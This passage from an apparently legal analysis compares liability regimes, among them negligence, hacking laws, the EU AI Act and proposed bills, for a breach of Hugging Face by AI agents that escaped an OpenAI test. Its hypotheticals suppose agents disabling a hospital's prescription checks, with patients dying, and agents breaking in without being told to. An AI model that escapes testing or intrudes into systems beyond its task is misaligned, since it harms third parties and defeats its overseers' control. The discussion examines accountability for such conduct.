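| Product Liability Directive | No specific precaution | Nothing |
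| Negligence | Reasonable care | Repair costs, perhaps more |
| Strict liability | No specific precaution | The same losses, without proof of carelessness |
| Hacking laws | No knowing intrusion | Damages, if OpenAI acted with the required knowledge or intent |
| Public nuisance | No unreasonable danger to the public | Safer practices at OpenAI, but no damages |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (bill) | Reasonable safeguards | Probably damages |

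### The same breach with different facts

Suppose the agents had entered a hospital's network and disabled the system that checks prescriptions, and three patients had died. Negligence law would become far more useful, because every American state lets families sue over a death caused by carelessness. Strict liability would also become far more useful, since the families would not have to show which precaution was missing, though they would still have to prove that the patients would otherwise have lived. OpenAI would very probably have to report the incident in California, and in the EU if the EU's Act applied to the test. The Kill Switch Act would be no more useful, because its exclusion for testing doesn't depend on how many people die. If "structured testing" includes a test that has escaped, the Secretary could not issue an emergency order even while the agents were inside the hospital's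 network.

If a start-up with $3 million had run the original test, it could pay at most 60% of Hugging Face's $5 million loss, and a tiny share of what the hospital's patients might claim. The AI Agent Accountability Act would still have some effect through its criminal penalties. The Kill Switch Act and SB 53's duty to publish a plan would not apply, because they cover only companies with at least $500 million in revenue. The EU's duties depend on the model rather than the company's size, so they would still apply if the start-up had developed a model with systemic risk. If it had only rented one, most of those duties would fall on the model's developer, who may not have known about the test.

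The analysis changes most when the agent runs on downloaded weights. If someone at home runs an open model and tells it to break into Hugging Face, the hacking laws work as Congress intended, because that person acted knowingly. If the person gave it a harmless task and the agent broke in without being told to, the case is as hard as OpenAI's, and the defendant is much poorer. The Kill Switch Act can't reach a private computer. The AI Act applies more strongly to the developer, who can no longer rely on the exemption for research before release, but its duties don't enable the developer to recall the downloaded copies.

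Hugging Face might also never learn who was responsible. When it announced the breach, it had analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions but could not identify the model behind them. It found out because OpenAI investigated its own systems and came forward, but a person using a downloaded model would have good reason to keep quiet.
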